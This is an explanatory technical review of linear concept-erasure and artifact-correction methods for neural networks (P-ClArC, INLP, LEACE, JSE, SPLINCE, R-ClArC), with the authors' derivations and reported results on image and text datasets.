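For the band-aids in ISIC 2019, Anders and colleagues report mean probabilities measured on the training set, because the official test set has no labels. "Mole", the class with the band-aids, averages 0.51 on unaltered images because about half of the photographs show moles.

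| Layer | Correct class: unaltered | Vector added | Added, then projected out | "Mole": unaltered | Vector added | Added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layers 4 and 10 the correction looks almost perfect. But nobody put a band-aid into a photograph to get these numbers.

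### Adding a vector and then removing it

The ImageNet and ISIC tests add the CAV to the activations and then apply a projection built from the same CAV. The result follows from the algebra. For any number *c*,

```
h(a + cv) = a + cv − v vᵀ(a + cv − z) = h(a)
```

because *v*ᵀ*v* = 1. The projection removes the added vector completely, whatever the vector represents. It would do so for a random direction, or for one that stood for lesion colour. In practice, Anders and colleagues mixed the original activation and the vector half and half, which also weakens the rest of the activation, so the scores don't return exactly to what the projection gives on unaltered images. The vector's own contribution still disappears.

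The ISIC results confirm this. At the input layer, adding the vector reduced the probability of "mole" from 0.51 to zero, so the vector can't have represented anything the network treats as evidence for a mole. Projecting it out still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83, which means that a useless direction passed most of the test.

A good recovery shows that the network can classify well without the component along *v*. If *v* had carried much of the evidence for the correct classes, holding that component fixed would have kept the scores from returning to their old level. So these experiments are better evidence about how much the correction harms performance than about its benefit.

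Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and added two checks. They checked that adding the vector raised the score of the artifact's class, a test that rules out the input layer in ISIC. They also compared heatmaps of real band-aid photographs before and after the correction. At layer 4, the mole often lost relevance along with the band-aid. At layer 10, the band-aid lost relevance and the mole gained it. The heatmap evidence isn't circular, but it consists of three example photographs, all of moles, for which the shortcut gives the right answer anyway. It doesn't cover the dangerous case, a melanoma with a band-aid, because the dataset contained none.

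Anders and colleagues tested the same correction on Coloured MNIST in two ways, by tinting the images and by adding the CAV to the activations. Adding the CAV reduced both networks' accuracy more, and the corrected network clearly outperformed the original in that test. The tinted images are the better guide to how the correction would perform in use.

### Shirt collars

Only one experiment reports how predictions changed on unaltered photographs. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to label faces as "male" or "female" in Adience, a collection of everyday photographs. It classified 94.02% of the test images correctly. Shirt collars are common among the men in the collection and rare among the women, so the network used a collar as evidence for "male". The researchers wanted to stop it from misclassifying women who wear collars.

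They fitted the direction on hand-picked pictures of men with and without collars, projected it out, and counted the predictions that changed:

| Layer | Men: errors fixed | Men: correct answers broken | Women: errors fixed | Women: correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The correction fixed a larger share of the network's errors than the share of correct answers it broke, but overall accuracy fell because the network had far more correct answers than errors. At 94% accuracy, the share of errors fixed must be about 16 times the share of correct answers broken to break even. At layer 10 the ratio is 21 for men and about 3 for women. If the network was equally accurate for both groups, then the correction fixed about 5 predictions and broke about 4 among 1,000 men. Among 1,000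 women, the group it should have helped, it fixed about 2 and broke about 8.

The input layer had the highest rates of fixed errors, although the direction there was meaningless because adding it made "male" less likely. Any disturbance of the activations flips some borderline cases, and some of those flips correct errors by chance. Fixed errors alone are therefore weak evidence that a correction has removed the shortcut.

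A successful correction should lower ordinary test accuracy somewhat, which could explain why the network no longer recognised some men once it stopped using their collars. But that can't explain its new errors on women, because removing evidence for "male" shouldn't turn a correct "female" into "male".

The projection probably pushes some women towards "male" because of how the training pictures were chosen. Men with visible collars also tended to have visible ears, and the heatmaps show that the direction picked up both. The clean mean *z* came from men too. If the direction contains features that are more common in men, the projection gives every woman a typical man's value for those features.

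The classifier also learned only from pictures of men, so it never had to distinguish collars from long hair or jewellery. On pictures of women, the direction responded to the outline of long hair, and the correction suppressed a pearl necklace as if it were a collar. It didn't reliably suppress real collars. In one picture, the collar gained relevance, and the changes were concentrated on the eyes and the hairline.

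Adding women to the sample wouldn't have been enough, because few of them would be wearing collars. Most of the collar pictures would still show men, and the fitted direction would partly represent being male. Pasting collars onto pictures of both men and women would address both problems, if the network processed the pasted collars enough like real ones.

### Tests with the artifact in the image

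Dreyer and colleagues provide a fairer test. They added an artifact to each of three datasets by brightening children's hand X-rays, hiding a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin photographs, and printing a timestamp on ImageNet pictures. For the fourth dataset, they used real collars in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where a network had learned to associate collars with non-blond hair. They projected out the pattern CAV after the last convolutional layer and did not retrain the network afterwards. The table gives accuracy in percent on images with the artifact, before and after the projection.

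| Artifact | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened X-rays | 49.8 → 77.4 | 46.3 → 70.7 | 44.3 → 35.1 |
| Hidden message, skin photographs | 34.9 → 49.0 | 56.8 → 59.9 | 62.9 → 29.6 |
| Timestamp, ImageNet | 43.5 → 62.6 | 52.9 → 61.7 | 53.2 → 54.6 |
| Collars, CelebA | 82.8 → 60.8 | 58.3 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 55.0 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve cases and fell in four. The method can work very well on a real change to the image. On the brightened X-rays, VGG-16 recovered almost all of its clean accuracy of 78.8%. The timestamp result is a little less relevant to shortcuts, because Dreyer and colleagues also stamped a few images from other classes and relabelled them "tench", which makes the artifact partly a backdoor.

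The failures on the X-rays and skin photographs are more likely due to entanglement than to a wrong direction. When EfficientNet-B0 got worse on skin photographs with the hidden message, it also got much worse on clean ones. For artifacts they had inserted themselves, Dreyer and colleagues could check the direction by comparing the pattern CAV with the average shift in activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 in VGG-16, and they describe the results for the other two networks as similar. They had no such check for the collars, where the outcome depended on the network.

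In 2026, Delzer and Bender obtained more consistent results when they applied P-ClArC to a ResNet-18 on nine small datasets with strong shortcuts. Accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut rose on all nine. On slides of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases, where the hospital's colour cast was the shortcut, average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 72.1%, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from 9.2% to 62.6%. The gain was smallest for portraits in which a person's sex was a shortcut for blond hair.

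But Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the network for up to 100 epochs with the projection in place, so some of the improvement may come from the training. They note that the layers before the projection must stay frozen during this training. Otherwise the network can learn to represent the artifact along a new direction, which the projection doesn't remove.

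## Erasing a concept so that no linear classifier can find it

Projecting out a direction disables only the linear classifier that reads the activation along that direction. A second classifier trained on the edited activations can still find the artifact. In the earlier example with two units (*t* + *n* and *n*, where *t* is the artifact's signal and *n* is noise), projecting out the filter leaves *t*/2 + *n* in both units, and a new classifier can still pick up *t*.

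Researchers trying to remove gender from representations of words and biographies developed several ways to edit activations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept. The same methods could be used on a visual concept such as a band-aid, although much of the evidence comes from text.

### Linear guardedness

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call activations linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them more accurately than by always guessing the more common answer. *LEACE* (2023) defines guardedness by loss instead of accuracy. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or logistic loss, no linear predictor may have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

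Under the second definition, activations are guarded if and only if their mean is the same with and without the concept, or equivalently, if every unit has zero covariance with the concept label. Equal means are enough because, with a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on a group of images is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. A linear classifier's average prediction is its prediction for the average activation, so if both groups have the same average activation, the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the logistic loss.

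The two definitions aren't quite equivalent. Suppose that along some direction 90% of the band-aid images have the value 1 and the rest have −9, while 90% of the clean images have −1 and the rest have 9. Both means are zero, so the activations pass the covariance test, but a threshold at zero still classifies 90% of the images correctly. Training with a convex loss would not find this threshold, because a constant guess already minimises the loss. An existing head with such a threshold could still use it.

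An edit of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b*, where *x* is now the activation itself, guards the concept exactly when *P* maps the covariance between the units and the label to zero, whatever the value of *b*. For a binary concept, this covariance points along the pattern CAV. P-ClArC with a pattern CAV therefore already guards the concept on the images used to compute the CAV, but with a filter CAV it generally doesn't.

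Guardedness does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Guardedness also depends on the dataset, because the means are computed over particular images. A whole collection of biographies can be guarded for gender even if the subset about nurses is not.

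### INLP and R-LACE

The method in *Null It Out* is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the obvious correction until it works:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project its weight vector out of the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project out its weights too.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats the majority guess.

For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension of the space. In the two-unit example, the first round removes the filter, (1, −1), and the second removes (1, 1), which leaves no dimensions. Projecting out the pattern instead would have guarded the concept in one round and kept unit 2.

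Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. To use INLP in a deep classifier, they erase the concept just before the last layer and then retrain that layer, because the projection may have harmed it. The retrained layer is a *refitted* head, whereas a *frozen* head keeps its original weights. The correction requires no training only if the head is frozen, and many published results for these erasure methods use refitted heads.

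Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the repeated rounds with a game between two players. One chooses weights θ to predict the concept, and the other chooses a projection *P* that removes at most *k* directions, to make the first player's loss as large as possible:

```
min over θ   max over P   sum over images of loss(t, θᵀPx)
```

With squared error and one direction to remove, the exact solution to the game is to project out the covariance between the units and the label. This direction is again the pattern, whereas INLP starts with the filter, which probably explains why INLP needs so many rounds. The logistic loss has no known closed-form solution, and the search is difficult because the set of projection matrices isn't convex. The R-LACE method instead searches a larger convex set, made up of symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie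 between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It alternates gradient steps for θ and *P*, and after each step for *P* it moves *P* back to the nearest matrix in the set.

They tested both methods on biographies, with gender as the concept to erase. A classifier predicted each subject's profession from the activations of BERT, a language model, and they refitted it after every erasure. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

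| Erasure | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Removing one well-chosen direction had the same effect as removing about 100 with INLP, and it reduced accuracy very little. When BERT was first fine-tuned on the professions, INLP also lost almost no accuracy (85.0%, against 85.1% without erasure).

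INLP's repeated search may not have been necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the group means from word vectors, in a single projection, and guarded the concept about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed the words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

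A projection can erase a concept by adding it to every input. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of face photographs to erase glasses, the projection added something like sunglasses to every face. No linear classifier could then tell who had been wearing glasses, but which value the images share clearly matters when the classifier's head is frozen.

### LEACE

Guarding a concept fixes which direction the edit must delete but leaves open how it treats everything else. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses this freedom to change the activations as little as possible. Among all guarding edits of the form *Px* + *b*, it has the smallest mean squared distance between original and edited activations. For a binary concept, the general solution reduces to

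```
r(x) = x − d dᵀS⁻¹(x − m) / (dᵀS⁻¹d)
```

Here *d* is the difference between the group means, *S* is the covariance matrix of the units, and *m* is the mean activation over all images. From right to left, the formula takes the activation's offset from the mean, computes its dot product with *S*⁻¹*d*, and subtracts *d* from the activation in proportion to the result. *S*⁻¹*d* is the direction of the unpenalised filter CAV and *d* is the pattern CAV, so LEACE measures the artifact with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern.

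This resolves a dilemma in the two-unit example. LEACE uses the filter to measure *t* exactly, then takes the excess out of unit 1, where the artifact's signal is. If a share *p* of the images contain the artifact, the results are:

| Edit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *t* + *n* | *n* |
| Project out the filter | *t*/2 + *n* | *t*/2 + *n* |
| Project out the pattern | constant | *n* |
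| LEACE | *p* + *n* | *n* |

LEACE removes *t* and keeps *n* in both units, so a head with weights (1, −1) can still cancel the noise. Projecting out the pattern prevents this.

An orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point of a given subspace, but it isn't the smallest edit overall, because guarding doesn't require the activations to end up in that particular subspace. LEACE finds its subspace by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then projects orthogonally in the whitened coordinates and reverses the whitening. In the original coordinates, the result is an oblique projection, which moves points along *d* but not at right angles to the subspace where they land.

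A layer with 512 units has about 131,000 distinct covariances, so any estimate of *S* will be rough unless there are many images. A rough estimate makes the edit larger than necessary but doesn't weaken the erasure. Substituting *d* for *x* − *m* in the correction term gives *d* whatever *S* is, so the edit always removes the difference between the means.

For a frozen head, the clean mean may be a better reference point than the overall mean *m*. In the table, LEACE uses *m* and leaves *p* in unit 1 for every image, so a clean image looks as if it contained a fraction of a band-aid. P-ClArC uses the clean mean, which leaves exactly *n*. Switching means changes only the constant *b*, so the activations stay guarded.

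### When the artifact and the class go together

In a dataset with a shortcut, the difference between the group means also contains part of what distinguishes the classes, as with the band-aids and moles, so erasing the concept also damages the evidence for the class. *Null It Out* shows this in a task of predicting a tweet's sentiment, where the concept to erase was whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English. When the two kinds of author were equally common in both sentiment classes, applying INLP and refitting the last layer lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. With an 80/20 split, it fell from 84% to 67%.

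A small model shows what goes wrong. Suppose that belonging to class 1 shifts the activation by a vector *c* and that the artifact shifts it by *u*. Let *q* be the share of class 1 among artifact images minus its share among clean images. The difference between the group means is then

```
d = u + q c
```

Any guarding projection *P* must satisfy *Pd* = 0, so *Pu* = −*q Pc*. Unless *q* = 0 or *P* also removes *c*, the artifact still has an effect after the erasure, and that effect now points away from the class the artifact used to accompany.

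If 90% of the artifact images and 10% of the clean images belong to class 1, *q* is 0.8. In units of the remaining class difference *Pc*, the four kinds of image lie at these positions:

| Image | Frequency | Position after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, clean | common | 0 |
| Class 0, artifact | rare | −0.8 |
| Class 1, clean | rare | 1 |
| Class 1, artifact | common | 0.2 |

The mean position is 0.1 for both artifact and clean images, so the activations are guarded. But the class difference used to be 1, and the two common kinds of image are now only 0.2 apart. The rare combinations should be easy to classify and the common ones hard.

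Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. In Waterbirds, an image dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) is the shortcut. They trained on images in which the background matched the bird 90% of the time and tested on images in which the two were uncorrelated. After LEACE and a refitted last layer, accuracy was 61% and 79% on the two common combinations of bird and background, and 91% and 95% on the rare ones. In one photograph of a waterbird, the water shifted the prediction of a classifier corrected with INLP toward landbird. They suspect that the erasure mixes bird and background features, a problem Kumar, Tan and Sharma had proved a theorem about in 2022.

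Guarded activations are uninformative about the concept only on average in the training data, where the artifact's remaining effect cancels the effect of the class. The cancellation fails when the artifact appears with a different mix of classes. *Null It Out* therefore makes too strong a claim when it argues that a head refitted on these activations "cannot take Z into account", where Z is the concept.

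In ISIC 2019, every photograph with a band-aid shows a mole, and so do about half of the others, so *q* is about 0.5. If the model holds, guarding the whole dataset would turn a band-aid into evidence against "mole", half as strong as the difference between a mole and the other lesions. Comparing only moles with moles, or using generated pairs, makes *q* zero, so *d* is the artifact's own shift. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar in their classifier experiments, where each round of INLP uses examples from a single, randomly chosen class. If one uses this *d* in the LEACE formula, the original dataset won't be guarded, since the class still helps to predict the artifact, but there is no reason to remove that information.

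### Separating the two subspaces with JSE

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method that Holstege and colleagues propose, looks for the class and the artifact at the same time. It assumes that each occupies its own set of directions and that the two sets are orthogonal. The algorithm has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Fit two logistic regressions together, one for the artifact and one for the class, with the constraint that their weight vectors are orthogonal.
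2. Project out the class direction and fit both again. Repeat until no proper class direction remains. The artifact direction found at that point is orthogonal to every class direction.
3. Project that artifact direction out of the original activations and start again from step 1, until no proper artifact direction remains.
4. Project out all the artifact directions together.

An artifact direction has to predict the artifact better than a majority guess does and better than it predicts the class. INLP already has the first requirement, and JSE adds the second to avoid deleting directions that mostly describe the class. JSE checks both with *t*-tests on the prediction loss, averaged over the four combinations of class and artifact. Needing all four combinations is a practical obstacle for the band-aids, because ISIC 2019 has no melanoma with a band-aid.

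The main experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a person's sex was the shortcut for blond hair. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether the first sentence contradicts the second, and the shortcut was "!!" at the end of the second. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet50 or BERT, edited the activations before the last layer, refitted a linear classifier, and tested it on data in which the shortcut and the label were uncorrelated. The correlation is given as the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, so at 0.5 the shortcut does not predict the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, all with a refitted last layer.

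| Dataset | Correlation | No erasure | INLP | R-LACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Waterbirds | 0.7 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 87.8 |
| CelebA | 0.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 80.0 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 74.4 |
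| MultiNLI | 0.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 75.4 | 76.5 |
| MultiNLI | 0.9 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 63.4 |

On Waterbirds, JSE made the classifier almost insensitive to the strength of the shortcut, while R-LACE and LEACE did worse than no correction. Another baseline, which trains against an adversary that predicts the concept, reached 70.2% on Waterbirds and 57.0% on CelebA at a correlation of 0.9, close to the results without erasure.

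On MultiNLI at 0.9, LEACE has better worst-group accuracy than JSE, but their average accuracies are almost the same (79.8% for LEACE and 79.9% for JSE). After JSE, the classifier is better on the common combinations (94% and 88%) than on the rare ones (74% and 63%), so it still relies on the exclamation marks. After LEACE, it is better on the rare combinations (92% and 90%) than on the common ones (69% and 68%). Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes the two concepts overlap in BERT, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are orthogonal.

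They tested that assumption on artificial data by placing the artifact and class directions 75 degrees apart. JSE then removed a little of the class and left a little of the artifact, but still did better than the other methods. JSE also separates the two less well when there are few samples and the correlation is strong. INLP got worse with more data, probably because more data make it easier to detect that the class predicts the artifact, and INLP then deletes the class as well.

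In another experiment, they trained BERT only on sentence pairs without "!!", so that it would not learn the shortcut. They then estimated the erasure from data that contained the shortcut and applied it to this model. JSE was the only method that did not reduce accuracy.

### Keeping the covariance with the label: SPLINCE

JSE achieves this by giving up guardedness. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, wanted to keep guardedness and still protect the task. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in some versions of the paper), makes the same minimal edit as LEACE but adds a second condition:

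```
P cov(x, t) = 0              (the artifact becomes undetectable)
P cov(x, y) = cov(x, y)      (the class label y keeps its covariance)
```

A closed-form solution exists unless the two conditions conflict. They conflict if the artifact occurs in all images of one class and in no other images, because the two covariances are then the same.

For a binary artifact and two classes, the solution has a form that is easy to compare with LEACE. If *e* is the difference between the class means, it is

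```
k = (eᵀS⁻¹d) / (eᵀS⁻¹e)
f = S⁻¹(d − k e)
r(x) = x − d fᵀ(x − m) / (fᵀd)
```

SPLINCE still subtracts along the pattern *d* but measures how much to subtract with a different filter, *f*. Since *f*ᵀ*e* = 0, the measured amount is uncorrelated with the class label, so subtracting it leaves the label's covariance with the representation unchanged. LEACE and SPLINCE are the same if *d* and *e* are orthogonal after whitening, because *k* is then zero.

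The size of the difference depends on the correlation. On biographies where gender matched the label "professor" 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with that label. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which for a binary concept is the projection along the mean difference, kept 0.1%. SPLINCE keeps all of it by design but makes a larger edit. On raw CelebA pixels, Holstege and colleagues erased smiling while preserving glasses, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. SPLINCE exaggerated the glasses feature by darkening the area around the eyes of people who wore glasses and lightening it for people who didn't.

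SPLINCE doesn't undo the reversal described above, because the relation *Pu* = −*q Pc* follows from deleting *d*, and SPLINCE deletes the same *d* as LEACE.

### Frozen and refitted heads

The same fact underlies a theorem in the SPLINCE paper. If two projections delete the same directions but send the activations to different subspaces, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes exactly the same predictions after either projection, provided the loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected activations, so the refitted weights can compensate for any difference between them. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE therefore lead to the same predictions from such a classifier.

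The choice can matter when the refit penalizes large weights or when the head stays frozen. With the penalty, a projection that shrinks the class signal puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because it would need large weights to compensate.

Holstege and colleagues tested the penalised case on two tasks: recognising professors' biographies with gender erased, and detecting toxic comments in English, French and German with the language erased. For each task, they fine-tuned a language model and refitted its last layer with a penalty. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL in both average and worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data. When they reduced the penalty on the biographies to 0.0001, the difference disappeared, as the theorem predicts. A weaker penalty might therefore have helped LEACE about as much as switching to SPLINCE.

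Correcting a shortcut without training depends on how well a projection works when the layers after it stay frozen. The researchers tested this by applying each projection to one of the five layers before BERT's last. SPLINCE again did better when correlations were strong, but only in the later of these layers. Activations in the earlier layers had little covariance with gender or profession, so there was little to erase or preserve.

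They also compared both kinds of head on the full set of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly related. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the classifier's accuracy on men's biographies and its accuracy on women's.

| Erasure | Accuracy, frozen | Gap, frozen | Accuracy, refitted | Gap, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
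| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

With a frozen head, the plain projection along the mean difference lowers accuracy by about three points, and LEACE avoids nearly all of that loss. SPLINCE offers almost no further improvement here. Refitting the head removes the differences in accuracy, even though this refit included a penalty. Most of the gap between men and women remains in every row, so making gender linearly undetectable did not make the classifier treat the two groups alike.

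The remaining results with a frozen last layer come from Llama language models, where retraining that layer usually takes too much computation. The researchers completed sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how a profession's stereotype affected the odds of "he" over "she". They also measured the effect of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 before erasure and by about 0.8 afterwards with all three methods. The factor for factual gender was 15.7 before erasure, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE preserved the factual information best but also inflated it. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 even with SPLINCE, and to 7.7 with LEACE. The stereotype factor ended slightly below 1 in every model with every method, so a stereotypically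 male profession made "he" slightly less likely, which may be another case of overcorrection.

In a second test with frozen Llama models, the task was to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL did in two of the three models. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied SPLINCE to several layers of Llama 2 7B in succession, possibly because it had to preserve a separate covariance for each of 40 professions.

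## Applying the projection only when it is needed

A constant projection changes the activations of every image, although very few images need it. Fewer than 1% of the photographs in ISIC 2019 show a band-aid. The others contain no artifact to remove, and changing their activations can turn correct answers into errors. In 2024 Bareeva and colleagues proposed Reactive Class Artifact Compensation (R-ClArC), which checks each image first and applies the projection only if a condition holds.

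### Two passes and a condition

The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and store the activation at the chosen layer.
2. Evaluate a condition *r*(*x*), which returns the set of artifacts to suppress in this image.
3. If the set is empty, keep the original prediction.
4. Otherwise, project the listed artifacts out of the stored activation and run the head again.

As a formula:

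```
h_r(a) = a                              if r(x) is empty
h_r(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)          otherwise
```

This is the joint projection for several artifacts, except that *V* and *z* refer only to the artifacts that the condition returned. The condition therefore leaves most clean images unchanged, and if there are ten known artifacts, an image with one of them loses one direction instead of ten.

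The extra computation is small if the edit comes late in the network, because the second pass covers only the head. If the condition depends only on the stored activation, the first pass doesn't have to run to the end. But one can no longer fold the edit into the next layer's weights, because it differs from image to image.

Leaving the clean images unedited need not weaken the erasure. If the condition identified the artifact perfectly, projecting out the pattern CAV would move the mean activation of the artifact images onto the clean mean, so the activations would still be linearly guarded. A nonlinear classifier could still tell the two groups apart, however, because the component along the pattern would be the same for all edited images but would vary among the clean ones.

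### Hurdles, horses and zebras

Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses hurdles as evidence for "horse". Hurdles are often striped, so their direction in activation space overlaps with the direction for stripes. Stripes are a shortcut for horses but valid evidence for zebras, so applying the projection to every input would make zebras harder to tell from horses. A better rule is to suppress the hurdle direction only when the network predicts "horse".

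Under this rule, the projection doesn't run on a zebra that the network classifies correctly, so the information about its stripes is kept. If a hurdle has made the network classify a dog as a horse, the projection runs and the head can change the prediction to "dog". The rule does badly on a zebra misclassified as a horse, because the projection then removes the information about stripes, which was the best evidence against the error. Requiring a hurdle detector to fire as well would help only if the detector didn't also respond to stripes.

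### Which condition to use

Bareeva and colleagues list five conditions and also test a combination of two of them.

| Condition | The projection runs when | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | the network predicts a class that the artifact accompanies | a list of classes for each artifact |
| Detected artifact | a separate classifier finds the artifact | examples with and without the artifact |
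| Both | the two conditions above hold together | both of the above |
| Artifact relevance | an attribution method shows that the prediction relies on the artifact | an attribution for each image and a threshold |
| Prediction strategy | the image belongs to a cluster that someone has marked as undesirable | clusters of activations or attributions |
| Human decision | an expert who has seen the heatmaps asks for it | an expert's time |

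Using the predicted class to decide when to apply the projection takes the least computation. For ISIC 2019, the researchers linked "mole" to band-aids and skin markers, and "benign keratosis", another harmless growth, to skin markers and reflections. This condition catches every image that one of these artifacts has pushed into a class linked to it. But the projection also runs on every clean image that the network assigns to those classes, and about half of ISIC 2019 consists of moles. The condition is also checked only once. If an image contains both a band-aid and a reflection and the network first predicts "mole", suppressing the band-aid may let the reflection change the prediction to "benign keratosis". The reflection isn't suppressed because it isn't on the list for "mole".

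Bareeva and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to detect each artifact from the activations of the layer they edited. These detectors were 88.6% to 100% accurate on held-out images. When a detector misses an artifact, the shortcut stays fully active. A false alarm applies the projection to a clean image, but if the detector flags 5% of clean images, clean accuracy can fall by at most five points.

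When an artifact is rare, most of the flagged images will be clean. Among 10,000 images with 100 band-aids, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of image finds 95 band-aids and flags 495 clean images. Other detectors can raise fewer false alarms but miss more artifacts. The filter that Xiang and colleagues used to clean their training data had a precision of 95.5%, meaning that only 4.5% of the images it flagged were clean, but it missed one patch in six.

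A detector can be accurate on held-out images without responding to the artifact itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear concept classifiers often score well while relying heavily on features that only accompany the concept. A band-aid detector that partly responds to moles would flag clean moles and could miss a band-aid next to a melanoma, which is the case the correction is meant to handle.

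A condition based on relevance would not trigger the projection for a band-aid that the network isn't using. Bareeva and colleagues left this condition and the one based on prediction strategies for future work. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) still treats how attributions should guide an intervention at test time as an open problem, including whether to edit the input or the activations and at which layer. Recognising a strategy requires useful clusters, which Delzer and Bender had difficulty finding when few images lacked the usual pairing of artifact and class. Having a person decide when to apply the projection avoids these technical problems but is practical only where an expert looks at each case anyway.

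### How much the directions overlap

Applying the projection conditionally is most useful when the artifact's direction overlaps with the directions of legitimate features, as one background object's direction did in the EfficientNet-B0 trained on the shortcut version of FunnyBirds. Bareeva and colleagues compared directions in this way for all ten background objects and all ten classes.

Of the 100 cosine similarities between object directions and class mean directions, 36 are above 0.5 in absolute value, though for one object none exceeds 0.33. The largest similarity is 0.90, and projecting out that object's direction leaves only 44% of the class mean direction's length. The overlap also doesn't follow the shortcut, since all ten objects accompany class 0 but five of their directions point away from that class's mean.

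In ISIC 2019, all three artifact directions overlapped with those of some classes.

### Results on FunnyBirds

The researchers compared the constant projection (P-ClArC) with three reactive versions, all using pattern CAVs from generated pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Correction | Backdoor, clean | Backdoor, artifact | Shortcut, clean | Shortcut, artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
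| ResNet18 | None | 98.8 | 12.1 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| | Constant | 40.1 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 100.0 |
| | If class | 40.1 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| | If artifact | 97.6 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 100.0 |
| | If both | 97.6 | 97.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| VGG16 | None | 98.8 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| | Constant | 59.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 100.0 |
| | If class | 98.8 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| | If artifact | 95.2 | 3.0 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
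| | If both | 98.8 | 27.3 | 91.8 | 97.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 99.4 | 6.1 | 86.6 | 97.0 |
| | Constant | 91.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| | If class | 99.4 | 6.1 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| | If artifact | 99.4 | 3.0 | 82.9 | 1.5 |
| | If both | 99.4 | 6.1 | 83.4 | 1.5 |

The make-up of the test set supports the earlier explanation that ResNet18 scored 100% on backdoor images because the constant projection made it give the same answer for every bird. Each class had 100 birds, and the percentages are consistent with 33 birds having a green box, all in class 0, which leaves 67 clean birds in class 0 and 100 in class 1. Answering "class 0" every time is right for all 33 birds with a box and for 67 of the 167 clean birds, or 40.1%.

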